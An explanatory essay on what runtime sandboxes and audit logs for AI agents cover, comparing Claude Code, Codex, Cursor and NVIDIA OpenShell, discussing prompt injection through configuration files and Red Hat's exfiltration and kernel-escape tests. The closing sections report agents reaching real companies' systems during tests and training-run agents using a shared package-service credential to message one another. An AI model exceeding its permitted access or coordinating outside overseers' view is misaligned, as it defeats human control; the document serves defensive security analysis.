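# What runtime sandboxes and audit logs for AI agents fail to cover

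## How sandboxes and audit logs for AI agents work, and what coverage means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a shell, a browser or a company's programming interfaces. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent's text becomes commands that change files, send messages or spend money, often with nobody watching each step. Organisations that use agents therefore rely on two controls from ordinary computer security. A runtime sandbox restricts the files, processes and network addresses an agent can reach, and the computer enforces those limits while the agent runs. An audit log records what the agent did so that somebody can check it afterwards.

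A sandbox restricts only the agents and actions that run inside it, and an audit log contains only the events that a program writes to it. The coverage of either control is the share of agents, actions or events that it reaches. Coverage is separate from strength, because a sandbox that nobody can break out of may still enclose only half of a company's agents, or half of one agent's actions.

### One task on a laptop

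Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a billing program. The request goes to the harness, the software that calls the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and stores settings, such as which commands need a person's approval. The harness sends the model the request, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. With most commercial models, this message goes to the provider's servers because the model runs there, not on the developer's laptop.

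The model returns text, part of which follows a fixed format that the harness reads as a tool call. The call contains the name of a tool (here the shell) and an argument (here the command that runs the tests). Before running the command, the harness compares the call with its settings and may ask the developer for approval. It then starts a child process, a new program that by default inherits the permissions of the program that launched it. In this case the child process is a shell, which starts the test runner. The test runner may start a small database and a dozen helpers, and one of the helpers may download a missing package. Every file access and every connection is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries it out.

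When the command finishes, the harness adds whatever it printed to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model's next output may be a file edit, another command, or a message that the work is done. A small repair can take dozens of these turns.

One line of model output has led to perhaps several hundred effects on the machine, which makes it hard to say where a check belongs. An enforcement point is where a program checks an action against a policy before the action takes effect. The harness can be an enforcement point, but although it has the full text of the command, it has no information about what the test runner will do once it starts. The kernel can also be one, but it handles each file access separately, with no information about the task the access serves. Some tool calls never reach the shell. If the agent uses an MCP server, a program that offers it tools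 or data through the Model Context Protocol, the harness sends a message to that server, which acts with its own permissions wherever it runs.

### Kinds of boundary

The lightest boundary is a set of operating-system rules. The harness starts the child process under restrictions that the kernel applies to it and, with the right settings, to everything it launches. On Linux, a seccomp filter limits which requests a process may make to the kernel, and an AppArmor profile limits which files it may open. These rules take little time to apply, but the process still works on the laptop's real files and uses the laptop's own kernel.

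A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. The developer shares the project folder with the container, and processes inside it cannot see the rest of the disk. The container still shares a kernel with the host machine. A small virtual machine boots its own kernel on simulated hardware, so hostile code that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that divides up the physical machine. A virtual machine uses more memory than a container, starts more slowly and makes sharing files harder.

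Outgoing connections pass through a network proxy, which checks each destination against a list of allowed ones. If a connection is encrypted, the proxy can usually read the destination's name but not the content, unless the organisation has set it up to decrypt traffic. Every such list allows some destinations, because a coding agent cannot finish many coding tasks without downloading packages. A permitted channel is a connection, credential or shared service that the sandbox allows because the agent needs it for its tasks.

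These boundaries combine well. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a taxonomy from Fujitsu Research of Europe, lists container or virtual-machine isolation, seccomp, AppArmor and filters on outgoing traffic together as defences against a breakout. It notes that unknown flaws in the kernel or hypervisor, or misconfiguration, can still defeat them. Some products bundle several of these boundaries. NVIDIA describes its open-source OpenShell runtime, still in early preview, as a separate sandbox for each agent, with an audit trail of every allow and deny decision, plus a policy engine and a gateway that evaluates actions before they reach the host.

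All of them act on whatever runs inside them, and somebody chooses what that is when the agent starts. That person may put only the shell commands inside, or the harness as well. If the developer launches the agent from an ordinary terminal with default settings, there may be nothing inside.

### Three records of one push

The test now passes, and the agent pushes the fix to the company's code repository. Up to three programs log the push, and their entries differ a lot.

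The enforcement point can record its policy decisions. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample record. It contains an identifier for the run, the user or service account, the agent, the action, the decision, the class of data, any approval, the budget before and after, the step that led to this one, and a hash of the result (a short fingerprint that changes if the result changes). In the paper's proposed loop, the runtime takes a candidate action from the model, checks it against the policies, executes it only if it passes, and then writes the record. The runtime also records refusals, so a decision log can include actions that the model proposed but the runtime blocked, which the target system's log usually lacks.

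The harness can keep an agent trace, which records the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. Of the three records, only the trace includes the text that led up to the action. It doesn't record what a tool does beyond the results it returns. For the earlier test run, the trace contains the command and its printed output, but not a file change that the test runner made silently.

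Finally, the repository server keeps its own log, as does any database, mail server or cloud service that an agent acts on. The entry for the push records the account, branch and time. Code on the laptop cannot normally alter this entry because the server runs elsewhere. But if the agent pushed with the developer's own credentials, the entry lists the developer and does not distinguish her work from the agent's. Attribution means tracing an action back through the tool, agent and delegation to the person or organisation that authorised it. In this case, it depends on matching the server's entry with the other records by time or a shared identifier. An audit trail is the set of retained records from which someone can later establish what an agent did, under whose authority, and whether it was allowed. None of the three records is enough for this on its own.

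### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea that a control must reach everything predates AI agents by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the United States Air Force about computers that people with different security clearances would share. Its threat model was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run any program. That description fits an agent with a shell fairly well, whether the threat comes from the model or from instructions an attacker has planted in a document the model reads.

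The report's answer was the reference monitor: the notion that a mechanism validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that implements the idea:

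- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured.

"Always invoked" is the condition about coverage. According to the report, if the designers suspend checking for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By the same reasoning, a harness or an MCP server that runs outside an agent's sandbox must be as trustworthy as the sandbox.

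Anderson showed the condition failing on the HIS 635 computer, which ran the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory. To read or write a device, however, the program had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the system, which acted on the program's behalf with the memory check mostly suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the supervisor as part of the checking mechanism would satisfy this condition but break another, that the mechanism be small enough to verify, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A coding agent has the same problem when its tight sandbox passes requests to a large, unconfined helper.

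The concept explicitly assumes that the system has identified every user correctly, that the hardware works and is in a secure place, and that nobody interferes with communications. For agents, the identity assumption is the problematic one, as the push under the developer's name showed.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder made "always invoked" a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and advised skepticism toward any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Many harnesses rely on such a remembered check when they let a user approve a kind of command for the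 rest of the session.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In those terms, a coverage gap is an object without a wall, or a second door without a guard. Such gaps last so long because normal use does not include attempts on improper paths, so nobody notices them. An agent that works outside its sandbox completes its tasks just as well, and probably faster.

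Saltzer and Schroeder also considered whether recording a break-in could replace preventing it. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but the owner will see the damage. They wrote that computer systems rarely relied on this method because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the stored evidence. Sending records to another machine as they arise weakens that objection, but doesn't help with events that were never recorded.

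### Coverage of agents, actions and records

A coverage figure means little until one knows what it is a share of. Three different shares matter for agents.

Coverage is the number of agents that run under a control, divided by the number that run with the organisation's data or credentials. The first number is easy to count. The second includes unmanaged agents, which are missing from the organisation's inventory or outside its policies, and those missing from the inventory can only be estimated. A security team that divides by the number of agents in its inventory leaves out the missing ones and overstates its coverage.

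Coverage of actions is the share of actions that meet an enforcement point before they take effect. Here the unit does most of the work. Take the test run again, and say that it involved one tool call and 300 file writes. A gate in the harness checked the tool call, so it covered 100% of tool calls and 0% of file writes. Both figures are correct. For a whole organisation the calculation has to weight each agent by how busy it is. If agent *i* performs *n*ᵢ actions, and a share *m*ᵢ of them meets an enforcement point, then

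coverage of actions = Σ *n*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ

where the sums run over all agents, including those outside any sandbox, for which *m*ᵢ is zero if no other gate checks them.

Coverage of records is the share of events that left a record containing what a reviewer needs. Tripathi and colleagues define an exact version of this, called audit completeness. They count an event *e* as complete only if its set of logged fields, *L*(*e*), includes every field in its set of required fields, *R*(*e*). On their test workload of 1,936 action events, a conventional runtime that checked user roles and a list of approved tools reached 71.9%, and their own runtime reached 98.6%.

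That is a large improvement, but a company could not simply compute the same figure for itself. The researchers assembled the workload, so they knew which events had occurred without relying on the log. A company learns about most of its agents' actions from the log. An event with no entry is then missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so it does not lower the percentage.

### Gaps, escapes, wrong settings and loose policies

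A coverage gap is the set of agents, actions or events that a control does not reach even when it works as designed. An incident report may describe three other failures in almost the same words, but each needs a different fix.

A sandbox escape is a breach of a boundary that was meant to hold, such as when code in a container exploits a kernel flaw to take over the laptop. It is fixed with a patch. A coverage gap is a place the boundary never enclosed. For example, an agent in a container edits a build script in the shared project folder, as its task requires, and the developer later runs the script from her own terminal. The agent's code then executes with her full permissions. This is a coverage gap, though it may look like an escape to her, because the container held but never enclosed her terminal. No patch to the container will close it. If the product's maker had promised to keep agent-written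 code from running on the host, the same event would be an escape, because the boundary was meant to hold there. Whether a failure is an escape or a coverage gap therefore depends on what someone claimed for the boundary beforehand, which is a good reason to write the claim down.

In a misconfiguration, the control could have covered the action, but someone set it up wrongly. Misconfigurations are hard to tell from coverage gaps when a program bypasses a network proxy. Many programs find the proxy through an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to each new process, and send their traffic there by convention. A program that ignores the variable connects directly. If the product's instructions tell the administrator to block direct connections and the administrator skips that step, that is a misconfiguration. If the product relies on the variable alone, direct connections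 are a coverage gap in its design, and every customer has it, even those who follow the instructions.

A policy is too loose when an action reaches the enforcement point and the rules allow something they should have refused. In the case of the push to the repository, suppose that any push to the main branch starts a build server, which uses its own credentials to deploy the new code to customers. The sandbox checked the push and allowed it, but didn't check the deployment because that happened on another machine. The rule for pushes may therefore be too loose, and the same command also led to a deployment that lies in a coverage gap. Tightening the rule would help, but the agent could then no longer deliver its work by itself.

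A near relative of the loose policy is the sound policy that a gate applies to wrong facts. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two with a simple bound. Let *c* be the true circumstances of an action and *ĉ* the description that reaches the gate. Then

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(*ĉ* ≠ *c*) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | *ĉ* = *c*)

Their proofs concern the last term, the chance that the gate decides wrongly on correct facts. The chance of wrong facts depends on labels and classifiers outside the gate. In their evaluation, the gate intervened on 798 of 842 unsafe events by refusing, demanding approval or redirecting the run. They attribute the other 44 mainly to mislabelled documents, incomplete tool descriptions and similar errors. The runtime reached a wrong decision on each of those 44 events, so they are not part of a coverage gap.

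### A company with 400 agents

A hypothetical company with 400 agents, each taking 100 actions a day, illustrates how the shares multiply. Its inventory lists 360 of the agents, and 240 of those run in a sandbox. Of the sandboxed agents' actions, 90% pass through the enforcement point, and 95% of the actions checked there are recorded in the decision log.

| Stage | Agents | Actions a day | Share of all actions |
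|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 400 | 40,000 | 100% |
| In the inventory | 360 | 36,000 | 90% |
| In a sandbox | 240 | 24,000 | 60% |
| Checked at the enforcement point | | 21,600 | 54% |
| Checked and logged | | 20,520 | 51% |

Each step looks adequate by itself, but almost half of all actions go unchecked. The company's dashboards don't show this. The company counts only the agents in its inventory, so it finds that 67% of its agents run in a sandbox, when the true figure is 60%. Even a careful analyst who estimates the actions of all the listed agents would conclude that 60% of actions are checked, when the true figure is 54%. The team that maintains the log reports 95%, which is correct as a share of checked actions but excludes the 18,400 unchecked actions a day.

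The table also shows which changes would increase coverage most. A perfect log would raise the recorded share from 51% to 54%. Routing every action of the sandboxed agents through the enforcement point would raise the checked share from 54% to 60%. Moving the 120 listed but unsandboxed agents into sandboxes of the same quality would raise the checked share from 54% to 81%. The remaining 40 agents can't be covered until someone finds them.

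The checked share depends heavily on the assumption that all agents are equally active. If the 160 agents outside a sandbox each perform 300 actions a day while the sandboxed agents stay at 100, the checked share falls to 30%. If the sandboxed agents each perform 300 and the others stay at 100, it rises to about 74%. Either seems possible. A company might sandbox its busiest automated agents first, or its heaviest users might find that the sandbox gets in their way and run their agents outside it.

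The last row covers only the decision log, so a repository server or database may well have its own record of an action that the sandbox never checked. The percentages also count every action equally, whether the agent is reading a help file or deleting a customer database. If the unchecked 10% of a sandboxed agent's actions are the ones that use production credentials, checking the other 90% may cover very little of the potential harm.

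### A published score, and what test evidence lacks

Tripathi and colleagues also define a "design coverage" score, and its unit is different again. They start from a set *F* of security artifacts, by which they mean the entries in published catalogues of threats and controls, and a set *C* of controls that the runtime can execute. An entry *f*ᵢ counts as mapped, with the value 1, if at least one control enforces, monitors or audits it, and otherwise has the value 0. The score is the average:

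Coverage(*F*, *C*) = (1/|*F*|) Σ mapped(*f*ᵢ)

Their preliminary evaluation covers six families of entries: the verification categories of the security group OWASP, the functions in the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, the layers of the MAESTRO threat model, fifteen threat classes, six component classes, and common agent architectures. For each family, they give a criterion and the corresponding controls. Unexpected code execution, for example, maps to a sandbox, a list of permitted commands and a block on network access.

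This is useful for checking a design, since any entry with no control is immediately visible, but it does not measure deployment. The invented company could score a perfect 1 with 160 of its agents outside any sandbox, because the score counts kinds of risk, not agents. The "or" in the definition also makes the score lenient, because a threat that the runtime only logs counts as much as one that it blocks.

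"Coverage is not proof of security," the paper states. The score establishes that each entry has at least one control path, but only tests can establish whether the control fires under attack. A check may exist and still fail to fire on some path through the program, and the paper's algebra does not prove that an implementation cannot bypass the gate. In the paper's own results, the runtime intervened on only 34 of 43 attempts (79%) to escape the sandbox or the network limits, the lowest rate among nine scenarios, even though the design had mapped that threat. The main cause was incomplete classification of commands. The researchers built the workload themselves, and the paper calls for repeated runs and for workloads built by others.

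Singh and colleagues, who focus on testing, use "AI sandbox" to mean a bounded, instrumented environment for trying out a system. It may be a simulator, a digital twin (a live virtual copy of a machine or plant), a range for staging attacks, a trial under a regulator's supervision, or a mock set of tools for an agent. A runtime sandbox on a laptop is narrower. People link the two when they infer from an agent's good behavior in the test environment that it will be safe with real access.

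The taxonomy grades evidence for such an inference as "absent", "weak", "moderate" or "strong" on fifteen dimensions, including containment, reproducibility and realism of the network. Under its weakest-link rule, a claim is no better supported than the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs. One of its four worked cases concerns agents in WebArena, which supplies self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, which supplies tools that keep their state between calls. Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks there, and someone concludes that it can safely use real accounts. Observation and reproducibility may both be strong, but evidence that permission gates contain the authority of a real account is absent. If the testers also left out irreversible actions and hidden instructions in the material the agent reads, the evidence on real consequences and attacks is weak. Support for the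 conclusion is therefore "absent", and adding more tasks will not raise it. The tests support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the tools and permissions it had in the test.

These grades are judgements by Singh and colleagues about configurations they specify, and they ran no new experiments for them, but the argument does not need the grades to be very precise. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, they point out that an agent can succeed at a task while having unauthorised effects on files, credentials or outside services, which a benchmark that scores only the finished task will miss. To check for such effects, they want a list of each tool's permissions, snapshots of the system's state and full transcripts. For any claim of containment, they also require a record that the control was active during the run. The invented company would therefore need such a record for each run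 of its 240 sandboxed agents, because a line in a settings file is evidence only that somebody intended a sandbox.

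## Parts of a sandboxed agent that run outside the sandbox

Proof that a sandbox was active during a run doesn't show which parts of the agent it enclosed. A coding agent on a laptop consists of several programs, and the shell commands in the billing example are only some of them. The harness also has built-in tools that read and edit files without starting a shell. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as after every file edit. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Other parts include MCP servers, some on the laptop and some elsewhere, and the harness itself, which often runs inside a code editor.

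A maker can sandbox any combination of these parts and call the result a sandboxed agent, so a buyer learns little from the term alone.

### Four products compared

Anthropic publishes an unusually full list of what the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, doesn't cover. As of October 2026, Anthropic says the sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for files and web pages run outside it, and the harness checks each call to them against permission rules before running it. Some sandbox restrictions don't apply to these tools. If a user adds a folder to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths, shell commands can't read it but the file-reading tool still can. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool either.

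Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do some background helpers. The model operates desktop applications on the user's real desktop, with a permission prompt for each one.

Even shell commands can run outside the sandbox. Users can list commands that always do, which is necessary for Docker because it doesn't work inside the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails, the model can request to retry it without the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person, a second model, or nobody reviews that request. If the sandbox can't start because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Administrators can disable unsandboxed retries and make Claude Code exit when the sandbox can't start.

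Anthropic's documentation of what runs outside the sandbox has become much clearer over the year. *Sandboxing*, the May 2026 version, listed only the built-in file tools and desktop control under its heading on what the sandbox does not cover. It also stated that the sandbox applied only to shell commands and their child processes, so the longer October list probably reflects better documentation, not a smaller sandbox. But readers in May had to infer that hooks ran outside it. The launch announcement, *Beyond permission prompts*, gave even less detail and promised that file isolation "ensures that Claude can only access or modify specific directories". Under the October defaults, sandboxed commands can write only to specific directories but can read almost the whole computer, and the file tools run outside the sandbox.

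OpenAI's sandbox for its agent Codex covers somewhat more. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* (June 2026), it applies to built-in file operations as well as to the commands that Codex starts, and Codex turns it on automatically in its default mode. By default, Codex working locally has no network access and can write only inside the active workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026). OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026) lists what falls under separate controls, including MCP servers, connectors to outside apps, browser and desktop control, and any action that a user has approved to run outside the sandbox. The list does not mention hooks, so it is unclear whether they run inside the sandbox.

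For MCP servers and connectors, the separate control is an approval prompt. Codex can ask for approval when a tool is labeled as having side effects, and always asks when it is labeled as destructive. The prompt does provide enforcement, but it depends on a label that the tool's author supplied. Tripathi and colleagues traced some of their runtime's wrong decisions to incomplete tool descriptions, and a missing label could cause the same kind of error in Codex.

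Unlike Claude Code, Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs terminal commands in a restricted environment by default, according to Cursor's *Terminal* (May 2026). As of August 2026, Cursor lists the defaults as read and write access within the workspace, no network access unless the settings allow it, and protection for certain configuration files. Cursor states these defaults for terminal commands, so they may not extend to MCP servers, hooks or the editor. Zed, which makes a competing editor, said in August 2026 that its sandbox covered the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not its other tools.

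Many makers start by sandboxing the shell, probably in part because they introduced sandboxes to reduce approval prompts, and shell commands caused those prompts. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and describes users who approve so many requests that they no longer read them. The 40% is the company's own figure and measures interruptions rather than safety.

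NVIDIA's OpenShell instead puts the harness inside the sandbox, along with whatever it starts there. The user creates a sandbox and then launches an agent in it, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, according to Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* (July 2026). Tigera sells a complementary product, so its description of OpenShell's limits deserves more caution than its description of how the runtime works.

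| Product, source and date | Inside the sandbox | Outside, or not promised | On by default? | Operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic, October 2026) | Shell commands and their child processes | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, desktop control, harness | No | macOS, Linux, WSL2 (Linux running within Windows) |
| Codex (OpenAI, June and July 2026) | Shell commands and their child processes, built-in file operations | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and desktop control, approved exceptions; hooks unclear | Yes, in the default permissions mode | macOS, Linux, WSL2, native Windows |
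| Cursor (Cursor, May and August 2026) | Terminal commands | No stated promise for hooks, MCP servers or the editor | Yes | macOS, Linux, WSL2 |
| OpenShell (Tigera, July 2026) | The whole agent, including the harness and local programs it starts | Remote MCP servers, and anything the user starts separately | Only for agents launched through it | macOS, Linux, WSL2 |

The "yes" entries assume that users keep the defaults, and many have reasons not to.

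Components that run outside the sandbox may still be subject to other checks, which vary a lot in quality. A built-in file edit does exactly what its arguments specify, so a harness can check it almost completely by comparing the path with its rules. With an MCP server, the harness can check the call but not what the server does in response. The harness starts hooks with the user's full permissions. The model doesn't choose them, so there may be little to check, but only as long as the agent can't change which hooks exist.

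### Why NVIDIA's red team wants configuration files locked

The AI Red Team at NVIDIA, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, addressed this problem in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026). The main threat it considers is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a code repository or the reply from an MCP server. The team calls three controls mandatory:

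- Block network connections except to known-good destinations.
- Block writes to files outside the workspace.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

One argument for having the operating system enforce an agent's limits is that the harness can't track what a command does after it starts. An attacker can therefore use a permitted tool to reach a restricted one, but operating-system limits apply to both. The argument is strongest for shell commands and much weaker for built-in file tools, where the harness does the work itself instead of starting another process.

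In many products, an agent's hooks, local MCP servers and skill scripts run outside the sandbox. Hooks are shell commands stored in a settings file, and local MCP servers start from commands stored the same way. An agent that can edit these settings or scripts can influence what runs outside the sandbox, even if every process inside stays within its limits. Editing plain instruction files can also change the agent's behavior in later sessions.

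A rule that protected only files outside the workspace would miss many of these, because agents often read settings from the project folder, which they must be able to change to do their work. Settings in a shared repository also reach everyone who clones it. NVIDIA therefore wants the agent blocked from changing such files even when the user would approve, so that only a person editing them by hand can change them.

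Claude Code, Codex and Cursor partly follow NVIDIA's rule. Claude Code blocks shell commands from writing to its settings, its hook and skill folders and its list of MCP servers, even inside folders they can otherwise write to, and users can't exempt individual paths. Codex makes its configuration folder read-only by default, though a custom profile can override this. Cursor protects what it calls sensitive configuration files. The sandbox enforces all three protections, but Claude Code and Codex let users approve commands that run outside it, and NVIDIA's rule makes no exception for user approval. Even when settings are locked, trusted programs outside the sandbox may later act on files written inside it.

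Running the entire editor inside the sandbox, including hooks, skills and MCP startup scripts, would address the cause, because a changed setting could no longer start a program with the user's full permissions during that session. NVIDIA recommends this, preferably with the sandboxed programs under a separate user account, but does not list it as a mandatory control, possibly because it is hard to do in practice. In a 2026 comparison of sandboxing tools for developers' own machines, the software consultancy VirtusLab found only two container-based projects that connected directly to an editor. None of the virtual-machine projects on its list supported running an editor inside. A developer who wants the strongest boundary may therefore have to give up the editor or leave it outside.

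The division into mandatory and recommended controls is based on the red team's experience, not on measured attack rates. But the central reasoning is easy to check because it depends only on some components running outside the sandbox, which Anthropic confirms for hooks and local MCP servers.

### Moving the whole agent inside

Claude Code users can sandbox the entire process without OpenShell. They can use Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, which applies the same operating-system limits to the whole process, or they can run Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Each option puts the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside the sandbox. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work.

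The harness must connect to the model provider and, with most kinds of login, a sign-in server, so the boundary has to allow those connections. It also has to write to its own configuration folder. That partly recreates the problem NVIDIA described, because a session that can change its settings can affect the next session, which someone may start without the outer sandbox. Anthropic tells users to explicitly block writes to the relevant paths. On Linux, the runtime builds its automatic list of protected files once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover files that the session creates later.

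A shell sandbox separates the harness from the commands it runs. A container with no inner sandbox puts them together, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything available in the container, including the Codex login. Adding an inner sandbox avoids this, but in a container without special privileges, Claude Code's inner sandbox needs a weaker mode that Anthropic recommends only when the outer container already provides enough isolation.

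Users may also lose some checks. Docker's sandbox for Cursor's command-line agent does not carry over the user's personal Cursor configuration from the host. As of May 2026, it also ran the agent without approval prompts by default. That default is reasonable if the goal is to protect the laptop, but actions the sandbox permits then take effect without anyone seeing them first.

Some parts of an agent remain outside the sandbox however it is set up. A remote MCP server runs on somebody else's machine, so a local sandbox can control only the connection to it. The harness also sends the model provider the same prompts and files with or without a sandbox.

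### What OpenShell checks, and for whom

OpenShell applies a written policy to each sandbox. As Tigera describes it, the file rules determine which paths the agent can read or write, and they stay fixed once the sandbox exists. The process rules limit which programs can run and what they can request from the kernel. All outgoing traffic is blocked unless the policy allows it, and the network rules can allow some kinds of request to a site and block others. A person can approve additions to the network rules while the agent works. Calls to language models pass through a router, which chooses the model and adds the real credential, so the agent never holds it.

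The kernel enforces the file and process limits, while a proxy checks each outgoing connection against the policy. Red Hat also mentions a supervisor, and points out that the supervisor and the proxy run on the same kernel as the agent they restrict. NVIDIA says the gateway evaluates actions before they reach the host, but that description is too broad to establish which actions the gateway handles, or whether it would catch one that the supervisor had let through. It seems safer to rely only on the checks that Tigera and Red Hat describe individually.

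According to Tigera, NVIDIA's technical documentation explicitly excludes three things from OpenShell's scope: agent identity and authentication, the governance of communication between agents, and communication across sandboxes. If a company runs 40 agents in 40 OpenShell sandboxes, each sandbox enforces its own policy without information about the others. People who use OpenShell must authenticate, but agents are given credentials, and no lasting identity connects an agent's actions across sandboxes. A message from one agent to another can comply with both agents' policies even if no one would have approved the exchange as a whole.

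Whether the exclusions still apply after NVIDIA's September 2026 release is unconfirmed. IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down "rogue" AI agents?* (October 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced OpenShell at the end of September, although Tigera and Red Hat had both written about the software in July. NVIDIA also announced Sentry, an authentication tool that monitors agents' requests and responses. Sentry could narrow the first exclusion, but IT Brew's short description doesn't establish whether each agent gets its own identity. The article doesn't address the other two exclusions. NVIDIA's Ali Golshan told IT Brew that a runtime should let an organisation "draw a deterministic line" that the agent can't reason its way around, but this claim is about the strength of the boundary, not traffic between agents.

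Tigera has a commercial interest in reporting these exclusions because its product supplies the missing functions, but its list is specific enough to use as questions for NVIDIA. Until a company has answers for the current version, it should plan as if all three exclusions still apply.

### Red Hat's test of two layers

In July 2026, Red Hat tested whether a runtime like OpenShell makes a virtual machine unnecessary, or vice versa. It set up three pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together) on its OpenShift platform, with the same container image, open-source coding agent and model in each. The first pod ran in a small virtual machine, using Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers feature. The second ran in an OpenShell sandbox on an ordinary container runtime, and the third ran in an OpenShell sandbox inside a virtual machine.

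In one attack, a command tried to send the agent's environment variables, which can include passwords and keys, to a server that stood in for the attacker. The other exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Red Hat started a fresh container on the same machine and checked a marker file there to find out whether the damage had spread.

| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
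|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel flaw | Contained | Spread to another container | Contained |

The leak was a coverage gap, because the virtual machine has no mechanism for filtering traffic. The kernel attack in the OpenShell pod was a sandbox escape, which a patched kernel would have prevented. The patch would not have stopped the leak.

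Red Hat also concludes from the kernel result that a successful attack on the kernel might alter OpenShell's proxy and supervisor, which do the checking, because they share that kernel with the agent. Red Hat did not test this. The same would apply to any security tool that shares a kernel with the program it restricts. Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof rules out this dependence.

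The benchmark is small, with six results from three pods. Red Hat had argued in an earlier article that each layer would miss one kind of attack, and it chose one attack of each kind for the test. It also sells one of the layers, and the result favors buying it in addition to the other. Repeating the tests would probably add little, since both outcomes follow from how the layers work and each attack succeeded in at least one pod. Testing more kinds of attacks would add more, as would measuring how well the agent could still do its job. Red Hat published its scripts and settings, so others can extend the test.

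Red Hat ran the attack commands directly in each pod, without involving the model, on the assumption that an attacker already controlled the agent. This is a sensible way to test a boundary, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would attempt either action. The test also didn't examine hooks, MCP servers or an editor, so it can't show how the layers would perform when a component runs outside the sandbox.

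The network policy allowed connections only to the server that hosted the model, which is too strict for most working agents. The test did not try to send data through that allowed destination.

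## Harm through connections the sandbox allows

Red Hat's test pods could reach only the server that ran the model, but few working agents could do their jobs with only that connection. A coding agent has to download packages, read documentation and push its work to a repository. An agent that handles invoices needs the accounts database and probably a mail server. The sandbox has to allow these connections, and an agent can do damage through them without escaping the sandbox.

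OpenAI faced this trade-off in the environment where it trains and tests models. Each run had its own container with tools such as a shell and a package installer. To keep containers away from public package registries, OpenAI had them fetch packages from its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository. Some runs could also reach web content through a centrally controlled cache. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that these controls balanced security against usefulness, because some tasks needed browsing or packages. The design was sensible, and many companies run a similar package service.

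### One upload, two tasks

A proxy that decrypts traffic can check a request's destination, method (such as download or upload), credential and content, but none of these shows whether anyone authorised the request for the current task.

Suppose the company with the billing program has its own package registry, and its sandbox lets agents download from and upload to that registry. A developer asks an agent to release version 2.4.1 of the billing library. The agent runs the tests, builds the package and uploads it. Suppose instead she only asks why another program crashes when it loads the library. The agent builds the same package and uploads it to test whether a fresh install fixes the crash. That night, thirty other programs automatically install the new version, and customers get wrong invoices because nobody had finished reviewing its new tax rules.

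The two uploads contain the same bytes and go to the same address with the same credential, so even a proxy that read everything would find no difference. A stricter proxy policy that blocked the bad upload would also block the good one. The difference lies in what the developer asked for. The harness has her request, but only as ordinary prose, which a person or a model would have to interpret before a program could compare it with an upload.

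Raftari (2026) argues in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that, in security tests, an attack on a simulated target can look like an attack on a real one, and that an agent's ability to reach a machine does not mean it is allowed to attack it. This difficulty is related to what Butler Lampson called the confinement problem in 1973, which is how to keep a program from leaking the data it receives.

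Raftari's preprint compares incidents from 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents breached a boundary in July, after months of using a shared service that the boundary allowed and nobody watched closely enough. At Anthropic and Google, people believed in a boundary that did not exist. News reports often described all of these incidents as AI breaking out, though only OpenAI's agents did.

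### A message board in the package service

On 12 May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It wrote a note in Artifactory, the package service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI, many runs shared one Artifactory credential for installing packages, and the agents used it to post messages without exploiting any vulnerability.

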